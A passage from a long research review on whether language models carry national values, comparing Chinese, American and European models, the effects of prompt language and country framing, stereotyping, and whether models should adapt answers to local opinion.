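*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, the largest comparison, tested ten Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Ernie and Kimi, and ten American ones, all versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The researchers compared the models' answers to World Values Survey items with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. They also used a morality questionnaire, covering care, equality, loyalty, authority, purity and rewards in proportion to merit, with 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. In the main comparison, they told the models nothing about nationality. They compared each model's Chinese answers with those of Chinese people and its English answers with those of Americans, which should have made any Chinese leaning easier to detect.

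All 20 models answered the morality questionnaire more like Americans than like Chinese people, and all 15 that answered every World Values Survey item did the same on that survey. On the survey items, the models' cosine similarity to Americans, which can be at most 1, was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. Chinese origin reduced this gap by only 0.03, from roughly 0.32 for an American model to 0.29 for a Chinese one. On the morality questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the developer's country made no detectable difference.

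Several survey questions contributed to the gap. Like the Americans, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than American ones. On the morality questionnaire, about a third of the gap came from the items on care. Both the models and the Americans rated these above every other group of items, while the Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. The researchers suspect that post-training explains the models' high ratings, since developers commonly train models to be harmless and many of the care items are about avoiding harm.

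The morality questionnaire is the weaker of the two tests because it barely separates Chinese participants from Americans. The Chinese participants' average answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. The models leaned towards Americans much more strongly than that, but the survey items are better evidence. Chinese and American respondents answer them differently, yet a model's country of origin has only a small effect on its answers.

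### Studies that found a national difference

Other researchers have found that origin matters. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT and two of ErnieBot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, on psychological scales that measure cultural differences. The models largely reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of the cultures their training data came from. A four-page workshop paper by Kan, He and colleagues (2026), *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, reports that Western models prioritized individualistic values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favored values such as harmony.

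In the most detailed study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) did not use questionnaires. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, from heads of state to activists, in up to six languages. The first prompt was simply a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then read its own description and rated on a five-point scale how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. The researchers had labelled each person with the causes that person supported or opposed, such as environmentalism or the European Union, so they could work out which causes a model's descriptions favoured.

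Western models were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minority groups and peace, and Chinese models were relatively critical of people who oppose the Chinese state. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists, while the Chinese models were much more positive about Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Because the prompt language and the developer both differed, this comparison can't separate their effects.

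The method is closer to ordinary use than a survey is, but it can't distinguish a model that writes generously about people from one that reads its own prose generously. The results reveal little about Europe because Buyl and colleagues put Mistral's models in one Western group with the American ones. They did find clear differences among the American models, so a European worried about American values would have to specify which company's. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were more like Grok, and Meta's were more like Gemini.

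Two Chinese models in the study also differed from each other. Baidu's favoured central planning, while Alibaba's was more positive about sustainability and disadvantaged groups. The researchers think Baidu was building for customers in China and Alibaba may have wanted to do well on international rankings. If they are right, a model's intended market may affect its values as much as its country of origin does.

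### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies made different comparisons. Kan and colleagues mostly compared models with each other, while *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared them with people. Suppose the average American rates the acceptability of divorce at 7 out of 10 and the average Chinese person at 3, while an American model answers 7.5 and a Chinese model 6.5. Comparing the two models shows that they differ in the expected direction, and comparing them with people shows that both resemble Americans.

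Xuelin Liu's team reported in 2024 that Chinese models were collectivist and American ones individualist, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* points out that the team's only human sample was 30 Chinese university students. The studies also tested models from different years. Tan and colleagues tested versions of ChatGPT and ErnieBot that first appeared in 2022 and 2023. Later Chinese models may have moved towards American answers by learning from similar text or from American models' output, but these studies didn't compare successive versions to check for such a change.

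The subject of the questions probably explains much of what remains. The Chinese government has stronger reasons to control what a model says about Tiananmen Square than about casual sex. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, including one about the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. Ten models treated the claims much like any other political topic, but two Chinese companies' models were reluctant to handle them, partly because of political censorship. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes research which found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 persists across languages and passes to models trained on R1's answers.

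Outside such topics, a model's Chinese origin can be hard to detect from its English answers. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found Chinese propaganda in one of 1,200 English answers from R1 and two of 1,200 from an OpenAI model. Both models produced more of it in Chinese, where R1 produced about one and a half times as much as the OpenAI model.

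A model's preference for its maker's country seems to come from post-training. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested seven small models from seven companies, each before and after post-training, on invented disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has crossed its border, and the model has to choose which side acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen was neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models shifted towards their maker's country, although with so few models the count alone could be chance.

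Models from the Chinese companies counted as taking "their maker's side" if they favoured China, and models from the three Western companies did if they turned against China. Mistral's model counted because it became less favourable to China, even though in English it was biased against France. Taking a country's side in a border dispute is also different from sharing its people's values. A model could defend every action of the French government and still answer questions about religion as Finns typically do.

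The Chinese evidence is discouraging for Mensch, but incomplete. If Chinese companies under a government order have produced models that give such American answers about private morality, a French company is unlikely to get distinctively French answers just by being in Paris. But there is little sign that the Chinese companies tried to change those answers, and they have evidently managed to change answers on subjects the state cares about.

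### Mistral's models

Few studies can show whether Mistral's models are closer to French values than American models are. The European Social Survey comparison included no Americans. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* mentions an earlier study by Simon Münker that included French models, but that study's human participants came from the United States and South Korea. Luther and Brown's workplace questionnaire allowed a direct comparison. Mistral Large's default answers were somewhat closer to Americans' answers than to French ones, and Llama, an American model, was much closer to the French than Mistral was. The test has serious faults, but its results don't support the idea that a French company makes a model with French values.

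In Worldcrunch, Sami Biasoni judged Le Chat progressive and "Anglo-Saxon" based on six questions, but most of its answers were milder than that description suggests. It answered that sharing pronouns at the start of a meeting could be inclusive, but that some people might find a requirement intrusive. It suggested keeping statues of sexist men and adding plaques. Biasoni praised its good sense for answering that it would utter a racist insult to save a life, which most of the other chatbots he had tried would not do.

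His best evidence is Le Chat's answers to a pair of questions about whether to accept "antifa" and far-right nativist movements. It answered that antifascist movements could be seen as a necessary response to the far right, and that nativist ones could be seen as an attack on democratic values. Le Chat did treat the two differently, but many people on the French left would agree with its answers, so they don't prove American influence.

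Le Chat's answer about systemic oppression, which Biasoni called Anglo-Saxon, is rather French in content. The answer included the claim that police use informal address, insults and brutality more often when checking the identity of young men perceived as Black or Arab. "Informal address" must mean saying *tu* instead of *vous*, a distinction that modern English lacks. The details resemble the findings of a 2017 survey by the Defender of Rights, a French public watchdog. Biasoni may be right that most French people reject the theory, but a model could have learned this answer entirely from French sources.

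Le Chat's usual answers were cautious and set out both sides, so Biasoni asked for short, sincere ones. His test therefore shows what the model says under some pressure.

### A French model on Xinjiang

Tristan Mendès France, a French specialist in online disinformation, reported a more alarming result in November 2026. For *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026), he asked models offered by European suppliers questions that are sensitive in Beijing, and collected 4,409 answers in French, English and Chinese. Mistral Medium denied that camps exist in Xinjiang, or simply answered "no", in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese. It never did so in French or English, though he collected only 10 answers in those languages for this comparison. American models denied the camps in 2 of 138 answers.

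A newer model, Mistral Large 4, refused in Chinese to write a tweet, a poster or a tribute for the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre, and sometimes cited Chinese law. Mistral did not reply to Mendès France's request for comment. He used the company's programming interface rather than its chatbot, Le Chat, which may add its own instructions. The 70 answers are strong evidence of this fault, but they are weak evidence about the model's politics in general because they all concern one subject.

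Bladon and Bent's experiment partly corroborates this. Switching from English to Chinese multiplied their small Mistral model's odds of favouring China by about 14, the largest such shift among the seven models. But in English the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers, so the size of the shift is unreliable. The same problem affects their finding that Mistral favoured France only when prompted in French.

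Chinese text on the web can't be the whole explanation, because American models also learn from it and they rarely denied the camps. Mistral may have used training material from a Chinese model, but there is no direct evidence of that. The clearest parallel is Amália, a model that the Portuguese state has funded with up to €7 million. Its developers used DeepSeek to write part of their safety training data and a tool from Alibaba to filter it. Mendès France found that Amália answered "no" to 26 of 36 questions about matters such as the camps and the 1989 shootings, including 9 of the 12 asked in Portuguese. The developers built Amália from EuroLLM, a European model that never answered "no" to these questions.

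The training data is a plausible cause of the denials, since Amália made them and EuroLLM, the model it was built on, did not, but the developers changed other things as well. Whatever the cause, a European state's model, built on another European model, repeated Beijing's position in Portuguese.

Euronews' *Europe's AI champion Mistral found to be spreading Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tested four Mistral models and judged all of them likely to use Russian propaganda in their answers. These failures are mostly factual errors rather than differences in values, but they matter here because buyers often treat a European label as protection against foreign influence.

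### What Europe is building

Mistral is the best-known European developer, but universities, companies and governments are building many other models. The most ambitious joint project is OpenEuroLLM, whose partners include Charles University in Prague, the University of Helsinki and the German company Aleph Alpha. The project promises in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* that its models will be open, comply with EU rules and preserve "linguistic and cultural diversity". It plans to evaluate them in all the EU's official languages, including for safety and conformity with the AI Act. Its listed goals don't include comparing the models' values with those of Europeans.

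The German model Teuken has the more explicit aim of reflecting European values better than English-centred models do. When Buyl and colleagues prompted it in French and Spanish, its descriptions of political figures made it an outlier towards progressive pluralism. That could mean the developers succeeded, if European values are progressive, but the researchers did not ask Europeans for their views of the same figures. A small model can also be an outlier for reasons unrelated to its developers' aim. None of these European projects appears to have published a comparison between its model's answers and the opinions of the public it serves.

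The closest evidence comes from an outside test by researchers at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal government's printing and identity-technology company. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 39 models for German public offices, 16 of them European. The models wrote about values drawn from the German constitution, such as equality, freedom and environmental protection, and the researchers scored how favourable the texts were. Another language model did the scoring first, and then a smaller classifier trained for the task. A score near 1 is favourable, and one near 0.5 is balanced or neutral.

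| Model | Developer's region | Score from language model | Score from classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Europe (Switzerland) | 0.960 | 0.904 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 0.986 | 0.871 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | United States | 0.976 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3 30B | China | 0.978 | 0.606 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0.964 | 0.588 |

European models got the classifier's highest scores on most of the values, followed by American and then Chinese ones. The language model scored nearly all of them highly, with little difference between regions except on freedom, where European models again came first. The two methods gave very different scores to individual models, as the table shows for GPT-OSS. Even within Mistral, the classifier gave Mistral Small 3.1 a score of 0.881 and Mistral Large 3 a score of 0.536, the lowest of all 39 models.

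Dalerci and colleagues cautiously suggest that European models may pick up German and European values in training. The evidence is slight, and the test couldn't distinguish European values from American ones very well, since most Americans also favour freedom and equality. A harder test would have models say what should happen when those values conflict, for example over hate speech, where German and American law differ.

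European origin didn't make models better at identifying German parties' positions either. In a test covering 64 parties, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini tied for first with 67% correct. The best European model, Mistral Small 3.1, got 64.5%.

### Capability and use

European models perform well on some office work. Mistral Large 3 was clearly the best at summarizing German texts in MÖVE, and an earlier Mistral model came first at answering questions, though 15 others were statistically tied with it. The American models tested were far from the newest. According to Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026), Mistral describes its latest model as the strongest outside China among those whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. This claim excludes closed American models and implies that the strongest downloadable model is Chinese.

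The national models are farther behind. One likely reason, according to *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026), is that the EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, while the United States had about 72%.

Many European institutions have chosen Chinese models that they can run on their own servers. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and six Qwen models were available on the AI service of Göttingen's university computing centre, which the German research ministry funds. It also reports that the French state's Albert platform, which serves more than 70 public projects, has offered a Qwen model for programming and, on trial, a DeepSeek model with a warning that some answers may be censored. Suppliers point out that the data stay in Europe. This protects the data but does not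 change the model's answers.

### Separate arguments for European models

People often give several reasons at once for building European models, and only some of them concern values. Kan and colleagues call for locally adapted models so that one culture's standards aren't applied to everyone. Buyl and colleagues think their results may persuade governments to support home-grown models that better reflect local views. Both proposals assume that developers would deliberately adapt their models. The evidence from Mistral suggests that otherwise a European model may turn out much like the others.

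Another argument for European models is that they add variety, which they can do without having European values. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, compares AI to the press. He argues that neutrality is impossible in both, and that governments should prevent monopolies instead of policing content. He concedes that any one model's leaning may have only small effects, but expects them to add up given how widely people will use AI. More independent developers would help even if some were Canadian or Japanese, but they would help much less if they all trained on the same text and copied one another's answers.

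A more practical argument is that a culturally familiar model does some jobs better. Tan and colleagues found that people whose cultural background matched the model's came up with more useful, though not more original, solutions to local problems. They found no such benefit for global problems. A French town hall might therefore gain from a model that reflects French culture, even if nobody's values were at risk.

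The argument from access has become the most urgent. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers the brief shutoff a hasty response to a suspected security failure and doubts that Washington would use such a power to coerce its allies. But the EU's most senior digital official asked for a guarantee of future access and did not get one. The argument would be just as strong if the American models had French values. An American guarantee that Europeans trusted would make it much weaker, but would not affect the argument about values.

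Security arguments apply to Chinese models at least as much as to American ones. Mendès France cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek wrote unsafe code 27% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% otherwise, a problem that keeping the model on a European server wouldn't fix.

The industrial argument is about who earns the money and keeps the expertise. In November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists published an open letter to EU leaders. Kostanic lists its five priorities: simpler rules, stronger capital markets, AI funding in the EU budget, leading research institutions and a competitiveness plan that heads of government would review. None of these concerns the values in the models.

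These arguments can lead to different choices. A government worried mainly about access could download an open Chinese or American model, which no foreign government could switch off, though a Chinese model might repeat Beijing's view of Xinjiang. A government worried mainly about values could take a model from any country, post-train it on examples judged by its own citizens, and compare the model's answers with a national survey. This would probably cost far less than building a model from scratch, and the comparison would show whether the training had worked, which a "made in Europe" label could not.

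## Whether the language or country named in a prompt changes the answers

Researchers have mostly tested models' default values in English, but a user in Lyon usually writes in French. If models answered French questions with French values, their English defaults would matter little in France. Besides changing the language, a user can try to shift a model's answers through country framing, which means telling it to answer as a person from a named country would. This can backfire. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a Finn, its answers moved away from Finnish opinion. They used only English prompts and warned that their results might depend on the language.

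### Ten imaginary Danes

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) looked for US-centric bias, which they define as a model's answers matching American values better than those of the country or countries where people speak the language of the prompt. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Danish and Dutch are useful here because each is spoken mainly in one country. If a model learns its values from the pretraining text in each language, its answers to Danish prompts should reflect Danish values. But developers do most post-training in English, so if that stage matters more, the answers should reflect American values even in Danish.

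The researchers typically told a model to imagine surveying ten random people about a topic and give their responses, and did not ask for its own opinions. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each imaginary person's statement as for, against or neither, and the balance of for and against became the model's score on that topic. The topics came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and included work, family, religion, politics, security and the environment. The human score was the share of survey respondents who answered on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint.

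Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the people a model produces when prompted in Danish accept abortion, 60% want stricter environmental rules and 30% want more respect for authority. If the real Danish figures are 90%, 70% and 40%, the three topics come in the same order and the rank correlation is 1, although every figure is 10 points off. If the American figures are 50%, 60% and 55%, the order differs and the correlation is −0.5. The method therefore shows whether a model ranks issues as a country does, but it shows little about whether the model gets the level of support right.

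In English, all six models matched Americans better than they matched English-speaking countries as a whole. Five of the six had a US-centric bias in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. The Danish bias appeared mostly in early models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, and the Dutch bias was smaller in larger Gemma models. The Portuguese result is good evidence that models don't carry American values into every language. But most native speakers of Portuguese are Brazilian, so it doesn't show that the answers fit Portugal.

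Models that were better at a language did not consistently match its speakers' values better. Gemma models that scored higher on language tests matched better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models this was true only in English, and in Dutch the higher-scoring models matched worse. The comparison included only three models from each company, so one unusual model could produce either trend.

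### Why noise limits the result

Rystrøm and colleagues found that the models often contradicted themselves. They measured consistency as the correlation between repeated sets of answers on the same topics, where 1 means perfectly stable and 0 means random. Repeated samples of real survey respondents scored between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. The models scored lower, particularly in languages other than English.

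Unstable answers lower a model's match with everyone. A standard formula from psychological testing gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(model's consistency × survey's consistency)

If a model's underlying views correlated with Danish opinion at 0.8, but consistency was only 0.3 for the model and 0.75 for the survey, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.38. The best matches in the study were around 0.4, while most pairs of countries had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Danes and Americans are far more like each other than any of these models is like either. Some of that gap is surely noise, but how much can't be determined from the study.

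Noise weakens the match with both Danes and Americans, so it is unlikely to explain a leaning that five of six models share. It could more easily hide a leaning, so the lack of bias in Portuguese is less certain than the bias in Dutch. Noise also makes progress hard to judge, since a newer model may match Danes better just because its answers are more consistent. In this study, consistency predicted a good match better than language skill did.

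### Language against country framing

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) made the largest direct comparison of the two methods in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. They asked ten models 63 questions in 11 languages and collected 332,640 responses. Hofstede's questionnaire about work supplied 24 of the questions, and the World Values Survey supplied the other 39. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral Large. Each language stood for one country, such as German for Germany and Arabic for Egypt. The languages did not include French.

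The researchers had to drop the prompts that gave no perspective, because some models kept switching between answering as a person and as a machine. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes answered that it was very important and sometimes that it was not important at all, since an AI doesn't need leisure. The main comparison therefore has three conditions: the local language with an instruction to answer as "a human", English with an instruction to answer as, say, a German person, and the local language with the same national instruction.

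Naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of its people than writing the prompt in the local language did. For each World Values Survey question, the researchers checked whether the models' answers varied from country to country as people's answers do. The average correlation was 0.23 with the local language alone, 0.44 with the country named in English, and 0.38 with both, so adding the language made naming the country slightly less effective. The researchers also compared each model's whole set of answers with those of the target country. The averages were 0.47 with the language alone, 0.55 with the country named in English, and 0.57 with both, so adding the language made almost no difference.

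The figures for three of the countries are correlations between a model's answers to 23 questions and the average answers in each country. Each figure is the mean across all ten models.

| Prompt | Match with Germans | Match with the Dutch | Match with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English, as a human | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| In German, as a human | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| In Dutch, as a human | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
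| In English, as a German | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| In English, as a Dutch person | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| In English, as an American | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

When prompts were in English and named no country, the models' answers matched all three publics about equally well. Switching to German made the answers noticeably less like Americans' answers, but also slightly less like Germans'. Telling the models to be German did bring their answers closer to Germans' answers, and even closer to those of the Dutch.

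In the Dutch row, models prompted in Dutch matched the Dutch slightly better than they matched Americans. This conflicts with the bias that Rystrøm and colleagues found in five of six models. Most of the models here are newer or larger than those six, and they answered different questions, speaking for themselves instead of inventing ten respondents. The gap of 0.03 is also too small to prove much. Whether a Dutch user gets American values probably depends on the model and the test.

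With nearly every prompt, the models' answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The exception was an instruction to answer as an Arab person. In English, this instruction brought the answers closest to those of Iranians (a correlation of 0.67) and Turks (0.62), but the correlation with Egyptians' answers was only 0.48. When the models were prompted in Chinese, their answers correlated with Germans' at 0.81 and with Chinese people's at 0.38. When they were told in English to answer as an Indian person, the correlation was 0.72 with Americans' answers and 0.20 with Indians'. People in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan give similar answers to these questions, so a model that resembles one of these groups will usually resemble the others. The pattern appeared in all ten models, including Mistral's, and "rich, secular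 and socially liberal" describes it at least as well as "American" does.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* also shows that changing the prompt's language changed the answers about as much as naming a country did, but mostly not in ways that matched the differences between people. Translation probably explains some of this. The official German version of the World Values Survey translates "having casual sex" as something closer to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, which might sound worse in any culture. On some of the questions that divide countries most, the models' answers varied much less than national averages did. The standard deviation of national averages on whether homosexuality can be justified is 59% of their mean, while the models' answers varied by 10% across languages and by 29% when the prompt gave them a nationality to adopt.

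### "Neutral" articles in French and English

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested political neutrality in 16 languages, including French. It used longer texts, such as news articles and reports, which are closer to ordinary use than survey answers. For each of 14 topics, 11 models wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten meant to be neutral. A simple classifier, trained to tell the supporting passages from the opposing ones, then scored the neutral passages by which side they resembled more. Each model's own passages therefore defined the two sides, separately in each language.

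The table gives some results, averaged over the 11 models. Zero is the average of all 16 languages on each topic, and a positive score means the neutral passages leaned more towards the supporting side than that average. The widest gap on any topic was 1.67, between Arabic and Japanese on democracy.

| Topic | French | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.47 | +0.43 | −0.45 |
| Democracy | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.52 |
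| Access to healthcare | +0.02 | +0.32 | −0.70 |
| Climate change | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.28 |
| Gender equality | +0.33 | +0.39 | +0.23 |
| Religion | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

A French reader and an English reader who ask for a neutral article about immigration may therefore get articles with different slants, and the French one will tend to be more favourable. The differences between languages do not consistently match differences in national culture. The English score on healthcare seems to reflect American arguments about it. But on climate change the English passages leaned further towards environmental policies than the French and German ones did, and on religion, where France and the United States differ greatly, the languages scored almost the same.

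Amayuelas and colleagues tested the cultural explanation by comparing each language's scores with its speakers' answers to the World Values Survey. They found no significant correlation on any of the 11 topics they could match. Grouping languages by civilization did not explain the scores either, and the two languages with the most similar profiles were Spanish and Russian. With only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a real link. The test was also weak for French because the data did not include France.

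Language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but both mattered much less than the wording of the prompt. Differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, accounted for 88% of the variation. Language-related differences accounted for about 7%, and model-related ones for between 1% and 2%. The effect of language changed direction from topic to topic, and almost none of it was a general lean, such as answers in French being further left on everything. All 11 models, including two from Mistral, showed roughly the same pattern.

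Some of that shared pattern could come from the translations, because every model received the same ones, made by Claude Opus 4.7. Swapping one near-synonym for another within a language, such as "about" for "regarding", moved the score by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language. A second set of translations would show how much of the language effect comes from the language itself rather than the wording of these translations.

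In a separate test, an AI model judged whether the 11 models argued for and against a position equally well. It found 14.5% of the pairs of texts uneven, usually because the supporting text was better, and the problem was worst for gender, immigration and climate change. The European model Mistral Large was even-handed in 98.8% of pairs, while American models scored both higher and lower, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 99.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 81.2%. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, although a check found no sign that it favoured its own work. An OpenAI judge was much more lenient, rating about 97% of a smaller set of pairs even-handed.

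### English and Chinese

Some studies of English and Chinese have found clearer cultural differences. In 2024 Zhong, Yun and Sun reported in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could express different ones when asked the same question in another. A model's size mattered more than whether it was Meta's Llama 2 or Mistral's Mixtral.

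In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang tested OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE in English and Chinese. In one task, the models rated statements about loyalty to a group, including one about respecting its decisions. In another, they showed how close people are to family or colleagues by choosing between diagrams of circles that overlapped more or less. Other tasks tested styles of thinking, such as whether the models explained someone's behaviour by personality or by circumstances. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, both models gave more individualist and analytic answers in English, and more group-minded and context-sensitive ones in Chinese.

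The difference also appeared in advice. Asked to help an insurance company choose between a slogan about "your future" and one about "your family's future", GPT favoured the individual slogan in English and leaned towards the family one in Chinese. Telling the models in English to "assume the role of a Chinese person" also moved their answers noticeably towards Chinese patterns.

These results are compatible with the much weaker effects in the 11-language study, because the two studies measured different things. Lu's team compared a model's Chinese answers with its English ones and found a shift in the expected direction. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared models' answers with people's and found that they were still far from Chinese opinion after the shift.

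English and Chinese are also an unusually favourable pair for finding a shift in answers. The models have plenty of training text in both, and psychologists have spent decades documenting differences between American and Chinese answers on these scales. Any shift between English and French would probably be smaller and harder to separate from the effects of translation.

### Stereotypes

Country framing makes a model imitate people from a given country, so its success depends on what the model has learned about them, some of which is caricature. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked about an ideal job, Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past windmills, cheese factories and tulip fields. Llama, answering as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

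*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) uses the latest European Social Survey to test whether models can stand in for survey respondents. Wang gave two small open models, from Alibaba and Meta, English descriptions of 685 real respondents from each of 30 countries and asked them to answer 42 questions as those people would. The descriptions covered 20 characteristics, including country, age, education, income and political leaning.

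Nearly all the useful information came from the country's name. When the prompt gave Alibaba's model only a respondent's age and sex, the typical correlation between its national averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country raised it to 0.52. The country's name alone also gave 0.52, and the full description gave 0.44. The model used the extra details, but they did not improve its ranking of countries.

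The simulated answers were almost useless for predicting individuals. Within a country, the typical correlation between a real person's answer and the simulated one was at most 0.028, while a simple statistical model using five personal characteristics reached 0.21. Simulated answers were only about 60% as spread out as real ones. The models gave something like a typical Pole's answers whether the description was of a farmer or a professor. Wang compares this to people's ideas of national character, which observers agree on even though the ideas don't match how people in those countries describe themselves.

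On 11 of the 42 questions, Alibaba's model ranked the countries backwards. The worst was the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82, so the countries it scored as most accepting tended to be the least accepting. The prompt gave the scale only as "1-5", and on this question low numbers mean agreement. A model that associates Sweden with tolerance might answer 5 to express strong agreement, which the survey counts as strong disagreement. Ten of the 11 reversed questions had scales that ran in this unexpected direction. When Wang repeated part of the test with both ends of the scale labelled in words, naming the country improved the ranking on most of the reversed questions instead of making it worse, so ignorance of Europe was not the main cause of the reversals.

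Even with the labels, the model was not a good source on European opinion. In the main test, averaging the survey results of a country's neighbours ranked the countries somewhat better than the model did and had less than a third of the model's error. Larger models may do better than the small ones tested. Still, the reversals show that researchers studying country framing could mistake a fault in the questionnaire for a prejudice in the model if they give it numbers without labels.

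Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari compared models' estimates of people's moral values with survey answers in "Moral stereotyping in large language models" (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). They had 90,802 people in 48 countries rate statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and asked models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to estimate the average person's answers in each country. According to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States and Canada care about morality, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

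The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. They persisted when the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and prompted the models in the same languages. The models again underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The main sample was recruited online and may be more educated and globally connected than the populations it represents, though that alone would not obviously make Western countries look better and the others worse.

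This is partly reassuring for western Europe. Atari suggests that models may be more accurate about countries with a free press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. But the models still make errors in Europe's favour, and millions of Europeans have family ties to the countries that the models judged worst. A social worker in Marseille who asks a chatbot what a Moroccan family is likely to care about could get a less accurate and less generous answer than if they asked about a French family.

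### Should a model adapt to national values at all?

Researchers disagree about what a good result would be. Rystrøm and colleagues treat a poor match with local values as a failing. Amayuelas and colleagues want models to be more consistent across languages, although they accept that an article about public transport can reasonably mention different institutions in Portuguese and in Chinese. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté decline to say whether differences between languages are good or bad, because the same change can bring a model closer to local opinion and make it less consistent across languages.

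The best argument for adapting answers to a language or country is that giving everyone the same answer also imposes someone's values. A single answer about caring for elderly parents will suit some societies better than others, and people in the others had no say in it. Local norms also often reflect practical knowledge. Advice to confront a boss bluntly may work in Amsterdam but get someone fired elsewhere. Adaptation is also clearly right when the user wants to know the average view in a country, as an insurer does when it chooses a slogan for a new market.

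A country's average view may not be the view of the person asking. In the median central or eastern European country that Pew polled in 2019, 46% of people said society should accept homosexuality. A model that adopted the majority's view there would contradict almost half the population, including most of the people with the greatest stake in the answer. It would also reinforce the majority, because users with a minority view that their family, school and local newspaper already reject would find the chatbot rejecting it too. Because the surveys are several years old, the view the model adopted might no longer be the majority's.

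Language is a poor guide to nationality as well. A message in French may come from Brussels, Dakar or Montreal, and one in Turkish may come from Berlin. Rystrøm and colleagues assume in their experiment that a Danish prompt comes from a Dane, and they acknowledge that matching models to nations may be too simple. A company could use the user's location instead, but a model could infer little from it about the values of a Turkish-speaking Berliner.

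Someone would also have to decide what the national values are. They could use survey averages, but governments may prefer their own list, as Beijing does with its socialist core values. A European government that insisted that chatbots reflect national values would find it harder to object when a less liberal government did the same.

One answer is for a model to reproduce a country's range of views instead of its average. If 70% of a public favours a law and 30% opposes it, the model would present both positions and accurately show how common each is. This is easier to defend and close to what Rystrøm and colleagues measure. It works well for questions about public opinion but less well for someone seeking advice, and it could still make a small minority's position seem weak just because few people hold it.

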